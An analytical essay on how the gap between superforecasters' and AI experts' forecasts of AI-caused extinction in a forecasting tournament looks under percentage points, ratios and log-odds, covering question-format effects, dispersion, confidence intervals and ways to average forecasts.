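People can misunderstand absolute numbers too. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, most dentists misunderstood the benefit of a treatment whether it was given in relative or absolute numbers, though slightly fewer did with absolute numbers. Many saw that a treatment was 25% effective and concluded that it would save 25 in every 100 patients from losing several teeth, when only 4 in 100 were at risk and it would save one of them. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease*, a review of studies on kidney patients, mentions a suggestion, backed by little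 evidence, that relative risks may be easier to understand.

*Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarises a review which found that people see 1 in 10 as less likely than the same ratio written with larger numbers. 300 in 10,000 should therefore seem more likely than 3 in 100. The review also favours whole numbers, a shared denominator and round denominators such as 100 or 1,000, and advises against mixing percentages with frequencies in one comparison.

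### Percentages or odds

In these studies, researchers told people a risk and observed their reactions. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people to estimate the risk themselves. It surveyed 912 college graduates, whom Williams describes as largely from the UK and the US. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger briefly wondered whether the institute had needed the tournament.

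The institute then asked the same sample again, using a different question format. Respondents saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a lifetime risk of death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, though secondary accounts sometimes swap these two figures. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than before.

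That is a fall of 2 percentage points, smaller than the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. In log-odds, it is a fall of 13.3 units, more than six times the gap. Whatever the reason for the revision, percentage points make it look minor, so they are a bad scale for studying how people estimate small risks.

The survey changed both the answer format and the examples beside it, so it cannot separate their effects. The examples probably caused much of the combined effect. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely examples, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought these respondents might be badly calibrated, or might only mean that the risk is very low. Something similar can happen in conversation. Karger recalled a *New York Times* podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, took an optimistic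 view of extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%.

Research on perception gives a reason to expect some of this. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* points out that the frequencies of different causes of death span six orders of magnitude, a wide range for one mental scale to cover, and that the mind adapts its scale to the context. A list of very rare events may help people distinguish between small probabilities, and a box marked "%" may make this harder.

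Examples of other risks can also help. Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first put it below one in a million, but after hearing the figure for lightning raised the guess to one in 70,000, much closer to the actual figure of around one in 50,000. Karger made clear that this was only one person answering one question. For extinction, nobody can check which format gives the more accurate answer.

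The tournament's headline figures may also depend on the format, since participants gave them as percentages. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader asked whether the experts' risk estimates might be an artefact of the response scale, and whether a different question could have led them to say 1 in 50,000. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the size of the effect in the public survey had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller in the tournament. The employee reasoned that most experts already had considered views, which left less room for the wording to influence them, and that superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public.

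The reader accepted both points but replied that they don't establish how much smaller the effect would be. The effect on the public was nearly six orders of magnitude. The reader gave an example in which the switch to odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. The superforecasters' median would then be 0.00038%, slightly higher than the AI experts' 0.0003%. If both groups' estimates dropped by three orders instead, the ratio would remain 7.9 and the gap would fall to about 0.003 percentage points. The institute's reply is plausible, and participants who had argued about the question for months are unlikely to be as suggestible as people filling in an online survey. But the institute had not yet tested its prediction on either group when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024. Until someone does, we can rely on the ratio only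 if the format changes both groups' estimates by about the same factor, and even then the gap in percentage points could change.

### How the gap was worded

The institute mostly avoided choosing a scale in its own announcement. It described the superforecasters' estimates of extinction and catastrophe as "considerably lower" than the experts', a phrase that identifies the more worried group but could describe 2% against 3% as well as 0.38% against 3%. It was more careful when it ranked the topics, specifying that the two groups were furthest apart on AI "in percentage point terms". Ranking the topics by ratio could give a different order.

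On the podcast, Karger preferred to describe the gap as a ratio. Karger put the superforecasters' figure for AI at "around 0.3%", which gave a tenfold difference, and later spoke of disagreement by "an order of magnitude". Karger also gave the AI figures as 6% and 1%, but these are the medians for extinction from any cause. They give a smaller ratio, sixfold, but a gap in percentage points almost twice as large as the one for AI. The podcast's summary and headings refer to estimates "so much lower" and to "stark differences", which suit the ratio better than the gap in percentage points.

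Expressing the gap as a percentage of a percentage causes more confusion. If AI experts' estimate of a risk is 690% higher than superforecasters', then superforecasters' estimate is 87% lower than the experts'. These sound like different findings because each uses a different group as the baseline. Many readers would also take "87% lower" to mean 87 percentage points lower. Farmer and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their own survey, where their question about the reduction in risk could mean either 10 percentage points or about 50%.

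The Science Media Centre's *Communicating statistics and risk responsibly* gives journalists the usual advice that relative figures often sound impressive but mean little without context. Here, giving both estimates supplies that context briefly. The median AI expert put the risk at 30 in 1,000, and the median superforecaster put it at about 4 in 1,000. Readers can calculate the difference or the ratio from these figures, but they cannot recover either estimate from "eight times as likely" or "less than three points apart" alone.

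## Does the gap grow or shrink with the date, the outcome and the kind of risk?

The figures of 0.38% and 3% are for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Tournament participants also gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, for catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people, and for other dangers such as nuclear war. On some of these questions, the gap is wider by one measure and narrower by another.

### 2030, 2050 and 2100

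Rose Hadshar gives the medians for all three dates in a summary of the AI forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. The gaps can be calculated from these medians.

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Point gap | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 | 5.30 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 | 3.61 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 | 2.09 |

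Between the forecasts for 2030 and 2100, the gap grows about 130-fold in percentage points, or from 1.6 million to 210 million expected deaths. But the ratio of the AI experts' forecast to the superforecasters' falls to a twenty-fifth of what it was. Moving someone from the superforecasters' forecast to the AI experts' would take 7.6 bits of evidence for 2030 and only 3 bits for 2100.

Karger and colleagues write that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. That is true when the gap is measured in percentage points, but the gap was widest for the first eight years of the forecast period when measured by ratio or log-odds.

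The rows of the table overlap because the risk by 2100 includes the risk by 2050. Subtracting each row from the next gives a rough estimate of the risk in each period, since the median forecaster may be a different person for each date. From 2030 to 2050, the superforecasters' median rises by 0.03 percentage points and the AI experts' by 1.08, a ratio of 36. From 2050 to 2100, the medians rise by 0.35 and 1.9 points, a ratio of 5.4. The relative gap for the second half of the century alone is therefore smaller than the headline ratio of 7.9.

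The AI experts also expected the danger earlier than the superforecasters did. About 37% of the AI experts' risk for the whole period falls before 2050, compared with 8% of the superforecasters'. The AI experts' risk per year is highest between 2030 and 2050, at 0.054 percentage points, and then drops to 0.038. The superforecasters' risk per year rises over the same periods, from 0.0015 percentage points to 0.007.

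The ratio of 200 is the least reliable number in the table because it depends on a very small forecast, one in a million. If the median superforecaster had said one in 100,000 for 2030, the ratio would have been 20, and the gap in percentage points would hardly have changed. The ratio would then have risen from 2030 to 2050 instead of falling, though 20 is still well above 7.9.

Another reason not to treat the steady decline in the ratio as a general rule is that it doesn't appear among the fifth of each group who were best at predicting other participants' answers. Hadshar gives medians for these 16 superforecasters and 5 AI experts, and their ratio is 3 for 2030, 40 for 2050 and 2.7 for 2100. With only five AI experts, each of their medians is one person's answer, so the rise and fall may well be noise. The gap in percentage points between these subgroups does grow with each later date,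 from 0.0002 to 0.08 to 0.15.

### Extinction and catastrophe

The same comparison for AI-caused catastrophe looks like this:

| Catastrophe from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Point gap | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 | 3.56 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.27 | 6.8 | 1.97 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 5.6 | 1.84 |

Again, the gap in percentage points grows with the date, while the ratio between the groups' forecasts falls, mostly before 2050. At every date, the gap in percentage points is larger for catastrophe than for extinction, but the ratio is smaller. Karger made both observations about the 2100 figures to Rodriguez and Harris.

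For 2100, the gap between AI experts and superforecasters is larger for extinction than for catastrophe, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Hadshar describes the experts' forecast as around four times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and around ten times for extinction, while the medians in the same summary give ratios of 5.6 and 7.9. In natural log-odds, the gaps are 1.84 and 2.09, a difference of 0.25.

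Nearly every route to extinction would involve a catastrophe on the way. Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast therefore gives roughly the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would end in extinction. For 2100 this is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts, a ratio of 1.4. The extinction ratio is the product of two smaller ones:

7.9 = 5.6 (whether there is a catastrophe) × 1.4 (whether it ends in extinction)

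Most of the relative gap for 2100 already appears in the forecasts of AI catastrophe. For 2030, the step from catastrophe to extinction adds more to the gap than it does for 2100. The superforecasters' medians for 2030 imply that 1% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and the AI experts' medians imply 5.7%. This 5.7-fold difference raises the ratio between the two groups' medians from 35 for catastrophe to 200 for extinction. These calculations treat each group's medians as if they were one person's beliefs, which they are not.

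Percentage points alone are not enough to compare the gaps on catastrophe and extinction, because a point of extinction risk means more expected deaths. One point of extinction risk is 80 million expected deaths, while one point of risk of a catastrophe that kills exactly 10% of people is 8 million. The catastrophe gap of 9.87 points includes the 2.62 points of extinction, which account for 210 million expected deaths. The other 7.25 points add at least 58 million, and more if the catastrophes are worse than the minimum. Although this non-extinction part of the gap is larger in percentage points, it accounts for more expected deaths than the extinction part only if those catastrophes kill more than about a third of humanity on average.

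The same contrast is sharper in the forecasts for all causes together. The median expert of any kind put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the chance of catastrophe at 20%, while the median superforecaster put them at 1% and 9%. The experts' figure is 6 times the superforecasters' for extinction and 2.2 times for catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points rises from 5 to 11. Rodriguez took the lower ratio as a sign that the groups were closer to agreeing about catastrophe.

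Part of that fall occurs because a probability cannot exceed 100%, which is only about 11 times 9%. But the log-odds gap also halves, from 1.84 to 0.93, so Rodriguez was right about how far apart the beliefs were.

### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

A forecast of extinction from AI combines a view about whether very capable AI will exist with a view about what it would do. No question in the tournament separated the two. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of human extinction, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that drive an equally profound transformation. It also asked about "transformative AI", defined as a jump in world output to more than 15% above the highest level of any previous year.

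Those who replied included 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts, depending on the question. The first row below shows their own forecasts from the tournament.

| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Point gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI (tournament forecast) | 0.225% | 2% | 1.78 | 8.9 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 4 | 2.3 |
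| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 2 | 3 |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 2 | 1.7 |

For 2100, assuming AGI almost triples the gap in percentage points and cuts the ratio by a third. A formula shows why the two can move in opposite directions:

risk = P(AGI) × risk if AGI arrives + P(no AGI) × risk if it does not

Suppose AI cannot cause extinction without AGI, so the second part is zero. One person gives AGI a 20% chance and thinks it would carry a 1% risk of extinction, for an overall risk of 0.2%. Another gives AGI a 40% chance and thinks it would carry a 5% risk, for an overall risk of 2%. Their overall estimates differ by 1.8 percentage points and a factor of 10. If both assume AGI is developed, their estimates differ by 4 points and a factor of 5.

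Assuming AGI effectively divides each forecast by that person's probability of AGI. This raises both forecasts, which usually widens the gap in percentage points. The ratio between them falls if the more worried person also thought AGI more likely, because the forecasts no longer reflect that disagreement. In the survey, the superforecasters' median rose by a factor of 4.4 and the AI experts' by a factor of 3. The log-odds gap fell only from 2.20 to 1.84, so most of the disagreement remained.

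That reading is doubtful because the survey and tournament questions differed in other ways. The tournament asked whether AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population to below 5,000, while the survey asked for the probability of human extinction without specifying a cause or a population threshold. A survey participant could reasonably have included nuclear war or a pandemic.

This might matter a great deal, as the survey medians of 1% and 6% are the same as those that superforecasters and experts of all kinds gave in the tournament for extinction from any cause, with no assumption about AGI. Taken literally, this would mean that assuming AGI added nothing to the total risk, which is hard to believe because both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Perhaps most people read the survey question as being about AI alone. Those who answered may also have had lower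 forecasts of total risk than the rest of their groups, since their tournament forecasts for AI were below the full groups' 0.38% and 3%. We can't tell from the published medians whether either explanation is right, so the fall in the ratio from 8.9 to 6 is only suggestive until someone asks the conditional question with the original wording.

The small number of AI experts is a further problem, because the median of 23 answers is just the twelfth-highest answer. The experts' median drops from 6% to 3% when the assumption changes from AGI to transformative AI, while the superforecasters' median stays at 1%. Changing the definition of advanced AI therefore halves the ratio between the two groups.

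Extending the date from 2100 to 2200 shrinks the gap or leaves it unchanged on both scales. Given AGI, the superforecasters' median rises by two points over the extra century and the AI experts' by one, so the point gap narrows from 5 to 4. The growth of the point gap between 2030 and 2100 therefore does not predict what happens later.

### Is AI the most divisive risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the two groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and most similar on nuclear war. The medians for other risks allow a check of this on both scales. In each row of the next table, the experts are specialists in that row's risk.

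| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Point gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 7.9 |
| Extinction: engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.99 | 100 |
| Extinction: nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.48 | 7.4 |
| Extinction: natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.008 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe: AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe: nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 4 | 2 |
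| Catastrophe: engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe: natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | −0.15 | 0.85 |

In percentage points, the gap between the two groups is largest for AI, for both catastrophe and extinction, as the institute reported. By ratio, AI also has the largest gap for catastrophe. For extinction, however, engineered pathogens have by far the largest ratio, at a hundredfold, and the ratio for AI is nearly the same as for nuclear weapons. The claim that the groups were most similar on nuclear war holds for extinction, excluding natural causes. For catastrophe, it holds by ratio among the human-made risks, but in percentage points the groups were closer on engineered pathogens.

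The gap for extinction from any cause is larger than the gap for AI in percentage points (5) but smaller as a ratio (6 to 1). It does not belong in the ranking, because it includes all the other risks and the 6% expert estimate comes from experts in every field.

The hundredfold gap on extinction from pathogens is based on very few people's answers. The organisers kept the question out of the main tournament because they worried that written arguments about it might contain dangerous information, so they asked it in surveys before and after instead. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 14 biorisk experts answered the first survey and 7 answered the second, so the 1% is the median of seven answers. Still, that median would have to fall below 0.08% for the ratio to be smaller than the one for AI.

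Much of this gap also opened during the tournament. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell by about a factor of ten, while the experts' rose slightly. Williams found the same pattern among people who had answered both surveys, so dropouts do not explain it. The ratio between the two groups' medians must have been around ten at the start, when the ratio for AI was 12. By this measure, the groups initially disagreed about equally on the two risks, and the gap then widened for pathogens and narrowed for AI.

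The figure for nuclear weapons needs checking, because some secondary accounts give the experts' median for nuclear extinction as 3% instead of 0.55%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the 13 nuclear specialists gave 0.55%, the 14 experts on existential risk in general gave 0.7%, and the 44 experts in other fields gave 0.19%. None of these three groups was close to 3%, so a different choice of experts cannot explain the discrepancy. Most likely, someone copied the AI experts' forecast for AI into the wrong row. If 3% were correct, the ratio for nuclear extinction would be 41 and the gap would be 2.93 points, which is larger than the gap for AI even in percentage points.

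Measured as a ratio, the gap for nuclear weapons can be larger or smaller than the gap for AI, depending on the expert group. The three groups' nuclear forecasts are 7.4, 9.5 and 2.6 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The general experts' ratio of 9.5 is higher than the 7.9 for AI, and the 2.6 for experts in other fields is much lower. On the podcast, Karger used rounded figures to describe the nuclear gap as almost tenfold and said it was similar to the one for AI.

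The ratio between the specialists' and superforecasters' extinction forecasts is similar for nuclear weapons and AI, but disagreement over how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction accounts for more of it in the nuclear case. The specialists' median probability of a nuclear catastrophe was only twice the superforecasters'. However, their medians imply that about 7% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2% for the superforecasters, a difference of a factor of 3.7 before rounding. For AI, the equivalent factor is only 1.4.

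The ranking in percentage points also depends on the date. The superforecasters gave nuclear catastrophe by 2030 a 0.5% chance and the nuclear experts gave it 1%, a gap of 0.5 points, compared with 0.34 points for AI catastrophe by the same year. For extinction by 2030, the gaps are almost identical, at 0.019 points for nuclear weapons and 0.020 for AI, although the ratios are 20 and 200. The gap for AI is clearly larger in percentage points only from 2050. The ratio for nuclear catastrophe stays at about 2 for all three dates.

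Superforecasters and experts agreed most closely on the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts and solar flares. Experts put the risk by 2100 at 0.004%, and superforecasters put it at 0.0043%. Karger called this one of the tournament's best findings.

However, matching medians can hide a lot of disagreement. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled all the participants' forecasts, converted them to yearly risks and left out answers of exactly zero. For each risk, Grilo then divided the 95th percentile forecast by the 5th percentile forecast. The ratio was about 489,000 for AI, making it the most divisive risk by this measure too. It was 5,760 for nuclear weapons and 66,500 for the natural causes on which the two medians almost coincide.

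## Is the gap large compared with the disagreement inside each group?

Superforecasters disagree with one another about the risk of extinction from AI far more than the median superforecaster disagrees with the median AI expert. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of that risk by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The medians of the two groups differ by a factor of 7.9.

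The figure of 100 billion comes from titotal, a blogger who measured in one article how much people's answers differ and guessed at the reasons in a later one, *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The measurements use the tournament's raw answers, which anyone can download in anonymised form from the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*.

### How widely the answers spread

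Half of the 88 superforecasters answered 0.38% or less, so their answers form a single clump next to zero on an ordinary chart from 0% to 100%. To show the differences within that clump, titotal drew a histogram of the base-10 logarithm of every answer, so that one in a thousand became −3 and one in a million became −6. Answers within the clump differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the superforecasters' answers as a whole span about eleven.

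The AI experts are closer together. Two of the 29 gave answers far below everyone else's, and the other 27 are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and near certainty. If that spread were exactly even, the middle half of the AI experts would run from about 0.4% to 14%. This interquartile range is wider than the gap between the two medians whether measured in percentage points (13 or 14 against 2.62), as a ratio (more than 30 against 7.9) or in units of log-odds (3.6 against 2.09). About seven of the 29 AI experts would give a lower probability than the median superforecaster. These figures are rough because they are read from the shape of a histogram, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the comparison.

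Among the 156 superforecasters and experts of every kind who gave an answer above zero, the middle 90% of answers ranged from just under one in a million to 37%. That range spans 13.3 units in log-odds, more than six times the gap between the medians.

Some of the most extreme answers may have been careless. Participants later recalled one teammate who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and another who expected fewer than 100 people to be born in the future. A few answers like these can widen a range by several orders of magnitude while barely changing the median.

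People disagreed even more about 2030 than about 2100. titotal found that the AI experts' answers for 2030 ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The superforecasters' interquartile range also tends to cover more orders of magnitude for 2030 than for 2100. The two groups' medians differ by a factor of 200 for 2030, compared with 7.9 for 2100, but a factor of 200 is only 2.3 orders of magnitude, while the AI experts' own answers cover ten. The 15 experts on existential risk in general disagreed least about 2100, with answers mostly within one or two orders of magnitude, but they too were deeply divided about 2030.

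The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is not very useful here because one extreme answer can largely determine it. For 2030, the superforecasters' standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points, or 26,000 times their median of 0.0001%. One superforecaster had answered 21.9% in the first stage. Among 88 answers, one that size would produce a standard deviation of 2.3 points even if the other 87 were zero.

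### Answers of exactly zero

Six of the seven people who gave extinction from AI a probability of zero were superforecasters. They may have thought it impossible, or they may have rounded a very small probability down to zero. The difference between zero and a very small probability is negligible in percentage points but infinite on a logarithmic scale.

For the histogram, titotal put the zeros at one in a quadrillion. This arbitrary choice is harmless in a picture, but it affects the geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting the result back. Counting the six superforecasters' zeros as one in a million instead would raise each of those six base-10 logarithms by 9. The average over all 88 superforecasters would then rise by 54 ÷ 88, or 0.61, making their geometric mean about four times as large even though nobody's opinion had changed. Smaller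 placeholders can bring the geometric mean as close to zero as one likes.

titotal avoided the problem by leaving out the zeros when calculating standard deviations of the logarithms. But this removes the most sceptical people from the sample, which makes the group look more united and more worried than it was.

The superforecasters' median stays at 0.38% whatever number replaces the zeros, because those forecasts remain at the bottom of the ranking. Leaving them out would move the median up by only three places.

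### How precisely each median is known

The middle of a group's opinions can be estimated precisely even when individual opinions vary widely. If researchers measure 10,000 randomly chosen adults, they will know the population's average height to within a few millimetres, even though individuals differ by tens of centimetres. Similarly, superforecasters' estimates differ by eleven orders of magnitude, but 0.38% could not be off by a similar amount as a summary of what they think.

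The tournament's organisers give a confidence interval for each median, calculated by bootstrapping. For a group of 29, a computer draws 29 answers at random from the group's answers, with repeats allowed, and finds their median. It does this thousands of times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of those medians.

The intervals for extinction from any cause are surprisingly narrow. The upper end is twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for experts and five times for the 15 general specialists. Extreme answers do not affect a median. Many people also answer in round numbers, so if a dozen of them say exactly 1%, the median can move several places up or down the ranking and still be 1%.

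If the participants were random draws from a larger population, the 95% interval for the median AI forecast would run from about the 35th to the 54th lowest answer for the 88 superforecasters, and from the 9th to the 21st for the 29 AI experts. These ranks depend only on the sample sizes. The 78 superforecasters who replied to the survey after the tournament had a median tournament forecast of 0.225%, so at least 39 had answered 0.225% or less. The 35th answer, the lower end of their interval, must therefore be 0.225% or lower. The 21 AI experts who replied had a median of 2%, so at least 11 had answered 2% or less, and the 9th answer must be 2% or lower.

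A simple model relates the spread of opinion to the precision of the medians. In this model, the log-odds in each group follow a bell curve, with the same standard deviation in both groups and centres 2.09 units apart.

| Standard deviation of log-odds in each group | Chance that a random AI expert is above a random superforecaster | 95% interval for the odds ratio between the medians |
|---|---|---|
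| 1 | 93% | 4.8 to 14 |
| 2 | 77% | 2.8 to 23 |
| 4 | 64% | 1.0 to 66 |

If the groups had the same distribution, the chance in the middle column would be 50%. Most of the AI experts' answers span three orders of magnitude, and an even spread over that range has a standard deviation of about 2. The range of 13.3 units for all participants suggests a standard deviation of about 4, but much of that comes from a long tail of tiny answers. So if you picked an AI expert and a superforecaster at random, the expert would probably be more worried two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. The tail has little effect on the medians, so the middle row better shows how precise they are. On that row the AI experts' median really is higher, but the odds ratio could easily be 3 or 20 instead of 8.1.

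A tournament with four times as many people in each group would halve the width of the intervals on a log-odds scale, but it would not reduce the disagreement among them, which the middle column shows.

### Answers that were not independent

All of these intervals rest on the assumption that the participants answered independently, but they had spent months in teams. If answers within a team of twelve had a modest correlation of 0.1, the variance of the team's average would be 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times what it would be for independent answers. The twelve would supply about as much information as six people working alone, and the intervals would need to be about 45% wider. The formula is for averages, but medians behave similarly. The interval in the middle row of the table would widen from 2.8–23 to 1.8–37.

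Participants had read the same background material, which for AI listed earlier estimates of 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. If participants moved their answers towards these estimates, their raw answers differ less than they would have without the list, and bootstrapping those answers would not reveal the effect.

Reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, raised some of these problems in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. According to *Deep Analysis*, a report by Anthropic's AI model Claude, their statistical criticisms were that the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly and that the organisers had not estimated how far the answers depended on each other, had not performed statistical inference, and had used inappropriate aggregation methods. The reviewers also asked whether dropouts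 had biased the results and whether displaying earlier forecasts had anchored participants.

The Unjournal had asked Claude to check whether the organisers acted on the evaluations in the version of the study published in a journal in 2025. Claude found new discussion of the design, including an admission that people find it harder to change their minds after taking a position in public, and a formal release of the data. It found no change in response to any of the four statistical criticisms, and less discussion of dropout than before. The organisers did not reply to the evaluations in writing. *Deep Analysis* carries a notice that its content is unverified, so its account of what changed still needs to be checked.

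The criticism about dependence seems right, and it matters for the size of the gap. The complaint about missing inference is too strong if taken literally, because a bootstrapped interval is a form of inference. A better complaint would be that an interval around each median is not an interval around the gap between them, which is what most readers care about. Neither kind of interval accounts for doubts about who volunteered or how the organisers worded the question.

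### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The reviewers' objection to the aggregation raises the question of how much the gap depends on using medians. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The geometric mean of odds is the arithmetic mean of the answers' log-odds, converted back into a probability.

We can use the five imaginary forecasters from the beginning, who answered 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 5% and 30%, to show how changing one person's answer affects each of the three summaries.

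| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Lowest answer falls to one in a trillion | 7.1% | 0.4% | 0.016% |
| Highest answer rises to 90% | 19% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried person's answer and barely changes with the most sceptical person's. The geometric mean of odds responds to both, but a sceptic can shift it much more, because an answer near zero can fall by another eight orders of magnitude, while an answer of 30% can rise less than fourfold. The median stays the same if either person's answer becomes more extreme.

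For these forecasts, the choice of average makes a bigger difference than the choice of group. Across the 156 non-zero forecasts of extinction from AI, converted to yearly risks, the mean is 0.12%, the median is 0.013% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.0055%. If those rates held until 2100, the total risks would be 8.9%, 1.0% and 0.43%. The mean yearly risk is about 22 times the geometric mean, while the AI experts' median yearly risk is 8 times the superforecasters'.

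The gap between the two groups would probably be much wider in percentage points if we compared means. If the answers of 27 AI experts were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, their mean would be about 13%, more than four times their median. A few high answers can also change the superforecasters' mean substantially. With 88 superforecasters, a single answer of 50% adds 0.57 percentage points to the mean, which is more than the group's median. The ratio between the means could therefore be larger or smaller than 7.9, depending on the answers of a few worried superforecasters.

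Using the geometric mean of odds would probably increase the ratio. The superforecasters gave more extremely low answers, so their geometric mean is likely to fall further below their median than the AI experts' does. How much further depends on how the zeros are treated. Some forecasting teams drop the highest and lowest answers before averaging, which guards against a single odd reply but would remove only one of the six zeros here.

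There is also some evidence in favour of the median. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's short-run forecasts with what happened, and found that the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. This result doesn't show whether the median is more accurate than the other two averages, and it comes from questions that had answers within a few years. On those questions, the median was no more accurate than simply extending past trends.

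### The people who best predicted others' answers

Another way to summarise a group is to take the median of the 20% of its members who best predicted other people's answers. Hadshar gives a median extinction risk by 2100 of 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters selected this way, less than a quarter of the 0.38% for all superforecasters. The five AI experts selected this way had a median of 0.24%.

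The AI experts who were best at this task were less worried than the median superforecaster. The gap between them and the other AI experts (0.24% versus 3%, or 2.55 units of log-odds) was also larger than the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. But there were only five of them, so a different scoring rule might have given a very different median. The difference among superforecasters, 1.47 units, deserves more attention because it rests on 16 people.

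The 0.088% estimate is not necessarily more accurate than the 0.38% one. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. There is some evidence that such people also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the skill carries over to forecasts for 2100. Superforecasters scored higher than experts on this skill only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members had spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers.

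The scoring may also have favoured low estimates for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Participants who were very worried about AI tended to overestimate how worried everyone else was. If two people each assume that others think much as they do, the one who puts the risk at 30% will miss both medians by more than 25 percentage points, while the one who puts it at 0.1% will miss by less than three. Under a score based on percentage points, the second person would look like a much better judge of other people's views.

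### Splitting the difference

A reader who trusts the two groups equally might want a single number between them. The ordinary average of 0.38% and 3% is:

(0.38% + 3%) ÷ 2 = 1.69%

Averaging the log-odds gives a lower number:

(−5.57 − 3.48) ÷ 2 = −4.52, which is a probability of 1.07%

These two compromises correspond to about 135 million and 86 million expected deaths. The first, 1.69%, is much closer to the AI experts' figure in relative terms: the experts' 3% is 1.8 times as high, while 1.69% is 4.4 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The second differs from each group's figure by a factor of 2.8.

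The case for averaging probabilities begins with an observer who believes that one group's figure is exactly right but has no idea which. To be consistent, the observer must put the probability of extinction at the average of 0.38% and 3%, which is 1.69%.

Averages of probabilities for separate periods also add up to the average for the whole period. If we treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs and split the risk at 2050, the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes 0.03% before 2050 and 0.35% after, and the AI experts' 3% becomes 1.1% and 1.9%. The averages for the two periods are 0.565% and 1.125%, which sum to 1.69%, the average of 0.38% and 3%. Averaging log-odds instead gives 0.18% and 0.82%. Those sum to 1.00%, but the same method gives 1.07% for the whole period, which would be awkward for a planner who needed a figure for each decade.

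Averaging log-odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after the groups' forecasts are combined. Suppose that both groups learn of a warning sign that is eight times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. The superforecasters' figure rises to 3.0% and the AI experts' to 19.8%, and the ordinary average of those is 11.4%. Averaging the original figures first gives 1.69%, which the same evidence raises to 12.1%. With log-odds, the answer is 8.0% in either order. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity.

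(Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, rather than of the odds, would fail a more basic test. It gives 1.07% for extinction and 98.30% for survival, which do not add up to 100%.)

The two rules differ most when one group is almost certain. If the superforecasters' median were one in a million, the ordinary average would still be 1.5%, because it can never fall below half of the higher figure. The average of the log-odds would be 0.018%. Defenders of the log-odds rule would say that great confidence should affect the compromise. But people are worst at estimating very small probabilities, and if the superforecasters' figure were zero, the rule would give zero whatever the AI experts thought. Here neither median is that extreme, and the choice of rule changes the compromise by a factor of only 1.6.

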